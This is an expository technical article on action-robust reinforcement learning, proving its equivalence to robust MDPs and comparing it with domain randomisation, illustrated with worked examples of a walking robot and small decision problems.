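# Action-robust reinforcement learning and its equivalence to domain randomisation

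## Background: robust reinforcement learning, adversaries and domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Robot engineers usually train the agent in a simulator, because training on a real machine is slow and can damage it. No simulator copies the machine exactly, so an agent that does well in simulation may do badly on the real machine. Robust reinforcement learning covers methods that try to limit this drop in performance.

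Action-robust reinforcement learning, one such method, trains the agent while an adversary (a second policy) alters the agent's actions to lower its reward. Domain randomisation instead trains the agent in many versions of the simulator that differ in physical quantities such as mass and friction. The two methods may overlap because a robot that weighs more than its designers assumed moves somewhat as if a force were opposing its motors.

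### A walking robot as a decision process

Suppose a two-legged robot has to learn to walk forward, and its designers have a simulator in which its torso weighs 10 kg. The real torso has a different weight, which nobody has measured since the battery was last changed.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the walker, a state is the joint angles and velocities at one instant, an action is the set of torques that the motors apply over the next fraction of a second, and the reward might be the distance gained minus a penalty for energy use. The transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s,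 a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

The return from one run of the policy is the weighted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The expected return $J(\pi, P)$ is the average return over many runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi, P)$ for one fixed $P$.

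The torso's mass changes only the transition dynamics $P$, because the same torque accelerates a heavier torso less. A walker with a 12 kg torso is therefore a different environment with the same states, actions and rewards. The 10 kg simulator is called the nominal environment, and the difference between its transition dynamics and the real robot's is called model mismatch.

Even two extra kilograms can make a policy fail, because optimisation uses everything in the model, including its errors. A walker trained only at 10 kg may learn to plant its foot at the last moment that still prevents a fall, because stepping earlier would slow it down, and at 12 kg that moment is too late. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, point out that neural-network policies are prone to exploit quirks of a simulator and arrive at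 movements that no real machine can make. The concern predates neural-network policies. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warned that optimal solutions of MDPs may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that practitioners estimate these probabilities from data and then compute a policy as though the estimate were exact.

### Worst case and average

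Both remedies replace the single $P$ with a family of environments $\mathcal{P}$, which the literature calls an uncertainty set. For the walker it might contain every torso between 8 and 12 kg. A robust MDP is the problem of finding the policy whose return is best in the worst member of the family:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P).$$

Iyengar interprets this formula as a game in which the decision-maker commits to a policy, and an adversary sees it and then picks the transition dynamics under which that policy performs worst.

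Domain randomisation puts a probability distribution $\rho$ over the physical parameters $\mu$ and maximises the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[\, J(\pi, P_{\mu}) \,\big].$$

This is the objective of Peng and colleagues, with $P_\mu$ standing for the simulator at parameter setting $\mu$. (Domain randomisation can also mean random lighting and textures for robots that use cameras. Here the random quantities are physical ones.)

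The best policy under one formula may not be the best under the other. Consider an example with invented numbers, in which the walker has two policies to choose from and the three masses are equally likely.

| Policy | Return at 8 kg | Return at 10 kg | Return at 12 kg | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 90 | 100 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Cautious | 60 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 54 |

The brisk policy has the higher average return, and the cautious policy has the higher worst-case return. But the average depends on $\rho$. If 80% of the draws come from 12 kg and 10% from each of the others, the brisk policy averages 35 and the cautious one about 55, so the cautious policy is better on both criteria. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents an intermediate formulation, the distributionally robust MDP, in which the agent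 maximises its average return under the worst distribution from a set of candidates.

A second difference is whether the dynamics stay fixed during a run. Iyengar proved that the usual way of solving an MDP, working backwards one step at a time, carries over to the robust problem when the family is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice of dynamics for one state and action places no limit on its later choices. An unknown mass violates this condition because a torso weighs the same on the left step as on the right, whereas a rectangular family would let it weigh 12 kg on one and 8 kg on the other. Iyengar concedes that such an adversary is not always appropriate, though he finds the effect mild when the agent must use one unchanging policy. There is still a strong reason to assume rectangularity. For families with no special structure the problem is NP-hard, as Xu and colleagues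 note, and no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Domain randomisation avoids this difficulty. Peng and colleagues draw a mass at the start of each practice run and keep it fixed until the run ends.

### Zero-sum games and saddle points

The adversary in Iyengar's reading picks transition dynamics. In a two-player zero-sum game the adversary picks actions. At every step the agent chooses $a$, the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the next state depends on both, and whatever the agent gains the adversary loses. If $J(\pi, \bar\pi)$ now stands for the agent's expected return when the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, a saddle point is a pair $(\pi^*, \bar\pi^*)$ such that, for all other policies,

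$$J(\pi, \bar\pi^*)\ \le\ J(\pi^*, \bar\pi^*)\ \le\ J(\pi^*, \bar\pi).$$

The left-hand inequality means that the agent cannot increase its return by changing only its own policy, and the right-hand inequality means that the adversary cannot reduce that return by changing only its own. An engineer cares mostly about the right-hand inequality, because it makes $J(\pi^*, \bar\pi^*)$ a lower bound on the agent's return against every disturbance the game permits, though not against any other.

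A saddle point may not exist if both players must act deterministically. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. If the players can randomise, then under fairly mild conditions the best return that the agent can guarantee (max-min) equals the lowest return to which the adversary can hold it (min-max), so the order of play does not matter. Tessler and colleagues trace this result to Shapley in 1953 and a generalisation by Maitra and Parthasarathy in 1970.

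### From H-infinity control to action adversaries

The idea of treating a wrong model as an opponent comes from control engineering. H-infinity control is a method for designing controllers that keep a machine stable when its model is inaccurate. It treats the gap between the predicted and actual states as a disturbance. The designer then bounds the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance into an error. If that factor is at most $c$, the small gain theorem guarantees stability for every stable modelling error whose own amplification, from error back to disturbance, is below $1/c$. A controller designed to withstand disturbances therefore also works for a whole family of machines, at least for stability.

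Morimoto and Doya brought this move into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper that they developed into a journal article in 2005. They explained why ordinary random noise is a poor substitute for an opponent. The standard noise model assumes that disturbances are not strongly correlated over time, but those caused by a modelling error can be. For example, the walker's extra kilograms pull it down at every step. Morimoto and Doya's method trains an actor, which controls the machine, against a disturber, which looks for the worst disturbance. The actor's reward includes a bonus that grows with the size of the disturbance it withstands, which stops the disturber from winning simply by making the disturbance larger.

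They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. Near the upright position, where the dynamics are approximately linear, the learned policies came close to the known H-infinity solution. For the full swing-up, they trained on a pendulum of 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested on one of 3 kg with a coefficient of 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard controller failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings, so the robust controller had worse nominal performance. A test on a single altered pendulum is weak evidence for robustness in general.

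In 2017 Pinto and colleagues applied the approach to larger neural-network policies in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversary applies forces to chosen points of a simulated body, such as the feet of a walker. They chose this over training across variations in every parameter that might differ, because they judged a complete list of those parameters infeasible. In their example, the adversary can simulate high friction by applying extra forces at the contact points, against the direction of motion.

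Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning first considers the objective of domain randomisation, which is the average return over possible transition dynamics. It rejects this objective because it assumes a known distribution over the dynamics, and because it expects many policies trained this way to fail in a different environment. It instead uses the average over only the worst fraction of outcomes, which finance calls conditional value at risk. The adversary's maximum force is meant to set that fraction, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller and worse fraction. The paper offers this correspondence as an intuition and does not prove it, though its simulated tests with altered mass and friction supported it.

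In 2019, Tessler and colleagues introduced an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. It either replaces the agent's action with probability $\alpha$ or contributes a share $\alpha$ to a blend of the two actions. They argued that the theory of robust MDPs did not make clear how to obtain the family of environments, and that the neural-network methods lacked theoretical guarantees. With an action adversary, the designer's choice of $\alpha$ determines the family. The older control-theoretic form also remains in use. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) treats H-infinity control as a two-player zero-sum game, as earlier work did, but uses neural networks and applies the method to a quadrotor drone.

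### From evolutionary robotics to dynamics randomisation

Domain randomisation developed separately, without an adversary. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) evolved robot controllers in crude simulators and wanted them to work on real robots. He divided a simulator's features into those with a basis in reality and those that are artefacts of the programming. He proposed varying the artefacts so much that a controller can succeed only by ignoring them. The realistic features should vary slightly, by roughly their likely error, so that successful controllers tolerate that error.

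Jakobi insisted that the simulator should change from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, he and his colleagues had added extra noise that was present in every trial, and evolution produced controllers that relied on the noise and failed on the real robot. He then tested a small wheeled robot that had to remember a light signal and turn the right way in a T-shaped maze. Before every trial, he drew new values for the corridor width (13 to 23 cm), the length of the first corridor (40 to 60 cm) and the robot's starting angle, among other things. The simulator had no T-junction and instead moved the virtual robot abruptly from one straight corridor to another. Controllers that succeeded reliably in simulation also worked in the real maze. A second experiment, with a larger robot that steered towards a triangle and away from a square, succeeded too. Jakobi also warned, as practitioners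 still do, that no reliable controller evolves if there is too much variation.

Peng and colleagues applied the same principle to reinforcement learning twenty years later. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most parameters stayed constant within a run, but the delay between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training. It also had a memory of past states and actions, from which it could infer the properties of the arm and puck. This matters when comparing the method with training against an adversary, because a policy that can infer the mass during a run has less need for a single cautious behaviour that suits every mass.

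Current advice favours selective randomisation. Lee's (2026) lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, list inertia, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor errors and outside disturbances as common things to vary. But Lee cautions that policies that must cope with very different dynamics may become conservative and lose precision even on the nominal robot. For precise or fast tasks, he recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only over what remains uncertain. The notes include no experiment to support this advice, though it agrees with Jakobi's warning.

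### Where the two lines meet

Peng and colleagues mention adversarial training as another route to robust policies, and Tessler and colleagues cite adversarial training and dynamics randomisation together as two practical approaches to the same robustness problem. Tessler and colleagues also offer the physical intuition that a heavier robot may be seen as an adversary applying force in the opposite direction. If that is right, training against an action adversary prepares a walking robot for a heavier torso, even if the torso never changes in the simulator.

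Training against an action adversary may, in some sense, be the same as training on randomised environments. This depends on which environments an adversary can produce by altering actions alone, and on when optimising for the worst case over a family of environments leads to the same policy as optimising for the average.

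## The formal result: an adversary on actions stands for a family of environments

Tessler and colleagues proved that the best policy against an adversary that takes over some of the agent's actions also has the best worst-case performance over a particular family of environments. The theorem applies to any task that an MDP can describe, so it is more abstract than the physical intuition that a heavier robot may behave as if a force were working against it. The proof takes a few lines, but the family needs more care because it is smaller and more oddly shaped than it first appears.

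### Two ways for an adversary to interfere

Tessler and colleagues define two problems on an ordinary MDP. In both, the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the adversary follows a policy $\bar\pi$, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's share of control.

In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. The robot therefore executes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

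$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), both players draw an action and the robot executes a blend of the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a, \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\quad \bar a \sim \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s).$$

The two draws are independent, so the adversary may know the agent's policy but does not see the action the agent has just drawn. In both problems, the goal is to find the policy with the highest return against its worst-case adversary, $\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J(\pi, \bar\pi)$.

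Suppose the walker's knee motor can apply any torque from −50 to 50 newton metres, the agent chooses 40, and $\alpha = 0.1$. In the PR-MDP, the motor applies 40 with probability 0.9 and the adversary's choice, which could be −50, with probability 0.1. In the NR-MDP, the motor applies a weighted average of the two choices at every step, which gives a torque between 31 and 41. Tessler and colleagues associate the PR-MDP with sudden events such as a push, and the NR-MDP with a constant interfering force. The NR-MDP needs actions that can be averaged, such as torques, so it doesn't work for choices like "turn left" and "turn right".

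Other versions of the problem add a perturbation instead of blending. The robot executes $a + \delta$, where the adversary chooses any $\delta$ of magnitude at most $\varepsilon$. With a limit of 5 newton metres, a planned torque of 40 can become anything from 35 to 45. The NR-MDP is the same game with a weaker agent, because the blend equals 0.9 times the agent's torque plus a perturbation of at most 5. The difference matters when the agent needs full power. If it commands 50, the blend delivers between 40 and 50, while the additive version delivers between 45 and 55, or between 45 and 50 if the motor cannot exceed its limit.

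### Why a fixed adversary amounts to a new environment

Take the PR-MDP and hold the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ fixed. When the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

$$P_{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = (1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha\,P^{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s), \qquad P^{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, b).$$

Here $P^{\bar\pi}$ gives the next-state probabilities when the adversary has full control. For continuous actions such as torques, an integral replaces the sum. The expected reward likewise becomes $r_{\bar\pi}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,r(s,a) + \alpha\,r^{\bar\pi}(s)$, where $r^{\bar\pi}(s)$ is the average reward in $s$ when the adversary chooses the action.

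So $P_{\bar\pi}$ has the form of ordinary transition dynamics, and training an agent against this one adversary in the nominal simulator is ordinary reinforcement learning in a different environment.

To turn this observation into a theorem, we compare the case where the agent and the adversary share control of the nominal environment with the case where the agent acts alone in the environment $(P_{\bar\pi}, r_{\bar\pi})$.

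1. Under shared control, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\sum_a \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$. This equals $(1-\alpha) P^{\pi}(s' \mid s) + \alpha P^{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s)$.
2. When the agent acts alone in the new environment, the probability is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P_{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s,a)$. The adversary's term does not depend on $a$, and the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ sum to 1, so the result is again $(1-\alpha) P^{\pi}(s' \mid s) + \alpha P^{\bar\pi}(s' \mid s)$.
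3. The same calculation shows that the expected reward in each state is equal in the two situations.
4. The expected return depends only on the starting state, the probabilities of moving between states and the expected reward in each state. It is therefore equal too: $J(\pi, \bar\pi) = J(\pi; P_{\bar\pi}, r_{\bar\pi})$.
5. Since this holds for every $\pi$ and every $\bar\pi$, minimising over adversaries gives the same number as minimising over the environments that they generate.

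Write $\mathcal{F}_\alpha$ for the set of all pairs $(P_{\bar\pi}, r_{\bar\pi})$, one for each adversary policy. Then

$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J(\pi, \bar\pi) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{(P', r') \in \mathcal{F}_\alpha} J(\pi; P', r'),$$

and the same policies attain the maximum on both sides. The right-hand side is a robust MDP. The appendix proof by Tessler and colleagues rests on the same substitution: instead of picking an action that changes the dynamics and the reward, the adversary picks the dynamics and the reward directly. They assume a finite set of states, which a walking robot does not have, but the substitution itself does not depend on that assumption.

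The result is stated only for the PR-MDP, but the argument carries over to the NR-MDP, where a fixed adversary generates the dynamics $\sum_b \bar\pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, (1-\alpha)a + \alpha b)$. The NR-MDP is therefore also a robust MDP, over a different family of environments, and so is the game with additive perturbations.

The designer chooses only $\alpha$, which may differ between states. Tessler and colleagues concede that, in exchange, the method cannot protect against disturbances outside the family $\alpha$ implies.

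### Rewards have to change with the transitions

The main text of the same paper defines the robust MDP slightly differently. It takes the minimum separately over a set of transition dynamics, $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^{\bar\pi}$, and a set of rewards, $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha r^{\bar\pi}$. The argument above supports only the version in the appendix, which maps the PR-MDP to a game in which a single adversary action determines both the reward and the next state.

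The two versions can disagree. Suppose that in some state the agent can either grab a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait. Waiting earns nothing now but leads to a later reward that nobody can prevent and that is worth 1 after discounting. The return from this state is therefore 1 whatever the agent and the adversary do. If the minimum ranges over rewards and transitions separately, it can combine the immediate reward of 0 from waiting with the future return of 0 after grabbing. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the state then appears to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, though no adversary can lower the return to that. This error can change the policy. An agent choosing between this state and one with a certain return of 0.95 should choose the first, but separate minimisation would make it choose the second.

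The theorem therefore requires the same adversary policy to determine both the rewards and the transitions. This requirement makes no difference if the reward depends only on the current state, or on the current and next states, because the transitions then determine the expected reward. It does matter for the walker, whose reward includes a penalty for the energy an action uses.

The energy penalty also makes the PR-MDP differ from physical model mismatch. Extra weight on the torso changes the transitions but not the reward function, whereas the agent in the PR-MDP incurs a penalty for torques that the adversary chose. A designer who wants only the transitions to vary can base the penalty on the torque the agent chose. The five steps still work, and the reward function is then the same throughout the family.

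### How large the family is

Suppose only two states can follow the current one, and the agent wants to reach state 1. It has two actions, which reach state 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. Let $\alpha = 0.1$.

An action adversary does the most harm by always playing the other action. The agent's better action then reaches state 1 with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. The adversary cannot lower this probability further, because every action in the simulator has at least a 0.1 chance of reaching state 1.

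Now suppose that with probability 0.1 the opponent can impose any transition, even one that no action could cause. It would send the robot to state 2 whenever it could, and the probability of reaching state 1 would fall to $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

Much of the literature on robust MDPs uses a third family, which contains all dynamics within a given $\ell_1$ distance of the nominal ones. The $\ell_1$ distance between two sets of next-state probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences. The matching radius is $2\alpha = 0.2$. An opponent can use the full radius by moving 0.1 of probability from state 1 to state 2, which lowers the probability of state 1 to 0.70.

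The table gives the full range of the probability of reaching state 1 in each family.

| Family ($\alpha = 0.1$) | After the better action | After the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures with transitions that some action can cause | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Mixtures with arbitrary transitions | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| All dynamics within $\ell_1$ distance 0.2 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

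Each family in the table always lies inside the one below it. Transitions that an action can cause are a special case of arbitrary transitions. A mixture with arbitrary transitions $\bar P$ differs from the nominal dynamics $P$ by $\alpha(\bar P - P)$, whose $\ell_1$ norm is at most $2\alpha$. The $\ell_1$ ball also contains dynamics that are not mixtures, because every mixture keeps at least $1-\alpha$ times each next state's nominal probability, while the ball lets an opponent subtract up to $\alpha$ regardless of that probability.

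The ball and the arbitrary mixtures coincide when the nominal dynamics are deterministic. The only possible next state then has nominal probability 1, and both sets contain exactly the distributions that give it probability at least $1-\alpha$. Many physics simulators are deterministic, so this difference often disappears in robotics.

For a robot, there is a large difference between arbitrary transitions and those that an action can cause. An arbitrary transition can take the walker from standing upright to lying on the ground in one step. An action adversary can only apply a bad torque for a fraction of a second, after which the body moves according to the simulator's physics. To make the walker fall, the adversary must interfere repeatedly, and the agent can correct the damage in between.

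The two probabilities in the first row of the table can't vary independently within their ranges, because the same adversary policy applies whichever action the agent takes. If the first is 0.73, the second is 0.10, and if the first is 0.80, the second is 0.17. The difference between them is always 0.63, which is 90% of the nominal difference of 0.70. In every environment that a PR-MDP adversary can generate, the agent's choice of action affects the next state exactly $1-\alpha$ times as much as in the nominal environment.

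The nominal environment is not in the family unless the agent's actions make no difference. But an adversary may copy the agent's own policy, and then the robot behaves as if there were no adversary. The agent's return in the nominal environment therefore cannot fall below the return it can guarantee over the family.

The restriction matters more for deterministic simulators. If the simulator always moves from $s$ to the same state after action $a$, every environment in the PR-MDP family also moves to that state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A deterministic environment in which the action always leads to a slightly different state than in the simulator is therefore not in the family for any $\alpha$ below 1. It may be in the family of the NR-MDP, whose adversary shifts the executed action at every step. The PR-MDP's proved guarantee thus covers occasional large errors but does not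 directly cover small permanent ones.

### What the equivalence proves in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns from a record of an expert's behaviour instead of from a reward function. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, considered a learner whose environment has different dynamics from the expert's. They used the equivalence to get a policy that is robust over a family of environments around the learner's own.

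In their main text, they define the family as the mixtures with arbitrary transitions and describe it as equivalent to an $\ell_1$ ball. They use $\alpha$ for the agent's share, so their radius of $2(1-\alpha)$ is the $2\alpha$ of the example above. They then appeal to an equivalence between robust and action-robust MDPs. Neither step holds in general. In the example, the ball gives 0.70, the arbitrary mixtures give 0.72, and the action adversary gives 0.73.

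The derivation in the paper is more careful than the surrounding text, because it contains an inequality where the word "equivalence" would lead a reader to expect an equals sign:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P' \in \text{arbitrary mixtures}} J(\pi, P') \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J(\pi, \bar\pi).$$

In an appendix, Viano and colleagues introduce the smaller set of mixtures that an adversary's policy can generate, and take the equality for that set from Tessler and colleagues. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the inequality follows. The equivalence is therefore proved only for the smallest of the three families. The inequality does not extend the guarantee to arbitrary mixtures, because the return that a policy guarantees against an action adversary may be higher than the return it can guarantee against an opponent with arbitrary transitions.

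The appendix also gives a bound on the gap between the two sides. The bound shrinks as the worst dynamics in the two families get closer. One step of the proof fails because it bounds the difference between returns in two environments by the difference between the best policies for them, although the environments also affect the returns. If the agent has only one action, the two policies are identical but the returns can still differ.

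The paper quotes another result that could fill the gap, at least for ordinary returns. If the dynamics of two environments differ by $d$ in $\ell_1$ distance and no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the best achievable returns differ by at most $\gamma R d/(1-\gamma)^2$. The worst members of the two families are at most $2\alpha$ apart, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is $1{,}980R$. No return can exceed $100R$, so the bound gives no information for a task with a long horizon.

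In a follow-up paper, *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) correct the definition. They define the family from the start as mixtures with the transitions that a policy can cause in the simulator. This lets them state an equality, which the five-step argument supports. They also avoid the problem of separate rewards and transitions, because their costs depend only on the current state and the next one.

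Both papers use the action-robust form because it needs only the nominal simulator. To minimise over a family of environments directly, a learner would have to build candidate environments and run policies in them. With an action adversary, the learner runs one simulator and sometimes substitutes a different action. This especially suits the 2022 setting, where the learner trains in a simulator and, apart from limited access for choosing $\alpha$, sees the real environment only through a batch of recorded states.

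The 2020 paper gives an example in which the idea works perfectly. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, which earns 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, which earns −1. The good action always succeeds in the learner's environment, but in the expert's it fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and leads to the bad state. The expert always tries the good action, so when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it ends up in the bad state in 10% of its runs. To match this record in its own environment, an ordinary imitator must choose the bad action on purpose 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this lowers its expected return by 1.8 from a possible 9. A learner that trains with $\alpha = 0.1$ has an adversary that makes the bad choices, so it can match the record without any loss of return by always choosing the good action itself.

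The example works because the expert's environment is exactly the one that the adversary generates by always playing the bad action. Viano and colleagues prove a general bound on the learner's loss that does not assume such a match. This bound is larger, and therefore weaker, for the robust method than for the ordinary one, by $2\alpha R/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The choice of $\alpha$ also depends on the family of environments. The 2020 paper suggests setting $\alpha$, the adversary's share, to about half the estimated $\ell_1$ distance between the two sets of dynamics. This is the right size for the ball, but it can be too small for the action adversary. In the two-state example, if the real probability of reaching state 1 is 0.70 and the nominal probability is 0.80, the distance is 0.2 and the rule gives $\alpha = 0.1$. The action adversary can then lower the probability only to 0.73. To reach 0.70,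 it needs $\alpha = 1/7$, or about 0.14.

The 2022 paper requires the real environment to lie in the family for some $\alpha$. This condition is strict, because the agent's actions must then have exactly $1-\alpha$ times their simulated effect in every state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the condition can hold only if the simulator is already correct. The paper's experiments change masses and friction in MuJoCo, a deterministic physics simulator, so the equivalence does not guarantee success there.

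### When the best policy has to be random

The PR-MDP and the NR-MDP also differ in the kind of policy that solves them. Let $v(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ when both players act optimally. In the PR-MDP it satisfies

$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \Big] + \alpha \min_b \Big[ r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,v(s') \Big].$$

The agent's action appears only in the first bracket and the adversary's only in the second. Each player therefore has a single best action in each state, whatever the other does, and neither gains by randomising. Tessler and colleagues use this to prove that the PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. They also prove strong duality for deterministic policies, which means the max-min and min-max returns are equal even when neither player may randomise.

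The worst-case return in a PR-MDP is therefore the same whether or not the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing its own. This slightly extends the theorem's guarantee to cover the nominal environment, which the original family leaves out. An adversary that sees the agent's action can generate that environment by copying the action every time.

The equation also shows why a robust policy is cautious. At each step the agent takes the action that would be best if the adversary could not interfere at that step, so the adversary affects the choice only through the values of later states. For example, the walker might have to choose between a narrow ledge and a wide path. On the ledge the return is 10 if the agent controls the next step and −50 if the adversary does. On the path the returns are 8 and 0. Without an adversary the ledge is better. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the ledge is worth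 $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ and the path is worth 7.2. The agent switches to the path once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.04. In a one-step task the adversary would not change the agent's choice, because there would be no later states.

In the NR-MDP the two actions meet inside the reward and transition functions, and the equation no longer splits. Consider a one-step task in which actions lie between −1 and 1, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the reward is the size of the executed action, $|a + \bar a|/2$. If the agent always plays the same $a$, the adversary plays $-a$ and the reward is 0. So every deterministic policy is worth 0. Now let the agent toss a coin and play 1 or −1. Against any fixed $\bar a$, the expected reward is

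$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1 + \bar a}{2} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1 - \bar a}{2} = \tfrac12.$$

The agent cannot guarantee more than this, because an adversary that plays 0 holds the reward to $|a|/2$. The coin helps only because the adversary cannot see how it lands. Otherwise, the adversary would cancel the result every time, and the reward would be 0 again.

When both players are deterministic in this task, the agent gets 0 if it must commit first and at least 0.5 if it can respond to the adversary. Strong duality therefore fails for deterministic policies. Randomisation restores it, with a value of 0.5 in either order. Tessler and colleagues prove the general point with a similar task in which the reward is the square of the executed action. For $\alpha$ up to 0.5, the best deterministic policy guarantees $(1-2\alpha)^2$ and the coin toss guarantees $(1-\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ these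 are 0.64 and 0.81, so using a deterministic policy can noticeably lower the guaranteed reward even against a weak adversary.

Randomising helps in both tasks because they reward extreme actions in either direction. Many control problems instead have one ideal torque and a penalty that grows on either side of it. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is a concave function of the executed action, the agent can replace any random policy with its average action and do at least as well against every adversary. The agent then needs only a deterministic policy, although the adversary may still need to randomise. A walker's returns may not be concave everywhere, because a small change in torque can decide whether it falls. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless train deterministic neural networks for both problems, and they acknowledge that this restriction can exclude the best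 policy in the NR-MDP.

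## The formal comparison with domain randomisation: worst case against average

The theorem concerns the worst environment in a family, whereas domain randomisation maximises an average over the family and so also needs a probability distribution over the environments. A distribution is easy to add to the theorem, but whether the two methods then produce the same policy depends on which distribution is chosen and how often the simulator draws from it.

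### Adversary policies as the randomised parameter

Suppose a designer writes down a distribution $\rho$ over adversary policies, draws one policy at the start of each practice run, and keeps it until the run ends. Averaging the equality from the theorem's proof over $\rho$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \bar\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi;\, P_{\bar\pi}, r_{\bar\pi})\big].$$

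The right-hand side is the domain randomisation objective, with the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ as the randomised parameter instead of mass or friction. The equality is exact for both the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP. But it covers only environments that an action adversary can generate, which need not include a walker with a 12 kg torso. It also involves no search for the worst case, because the designer has fixed $\rho$ in advance.

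Some roboticists already use "domain randomisation" in this wider sense. *HiLo* (2025), a paper on humanoid walking, adds random torques to the joints of a simulated robot, delays its actions, and calls the combination "simple domain randomization".

### Where the average and the worst case disagree

In a harsher version of the earlier choice between a ledge and a wide path, the walker can take an edge path or an inland path from the start state. On the edge path, going forward earns 10 and stepping sideways earns −100. On the inland path, the same actions earn 8 and 0. The walker always tries to go forward, but on either path its action is replaced with probability $\alpha = 0.03$.

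| What replaces the action | Edge path | Inland path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | Edge |
| A uniformly random action | 8.35 | 7.88 | Edge |
| The worst action | 6.70 | 7.76 | Inland |

A worst-case adversary always chooses the sideways step, so the edge path is worth $0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 100 = 6.7$. Random replacement goes forward half the time, so the walker steps sideways with probability only 0.015, and the edge path is worth $0.985 \times 10 - 0.015 \times 100 = 8.35$. Interfering with the choice of path would not change which path the agent should try to take. Because random replacement is one of the policies open to the adversary, both kinds of training use environments from the same family, with the same $\alpha$, but they produce different policies.

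The inland path is better when the total probability of a sideways step exceeds $2/102$, or about 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.03$, any distribution that makes the replacement a sideways step more than about 65% of the time leads the agent inland, so the designer doesn't need to find the exact worst case here. Uniformly random replacement would also lead the agent inland if $\alpha$ were above 0.04.

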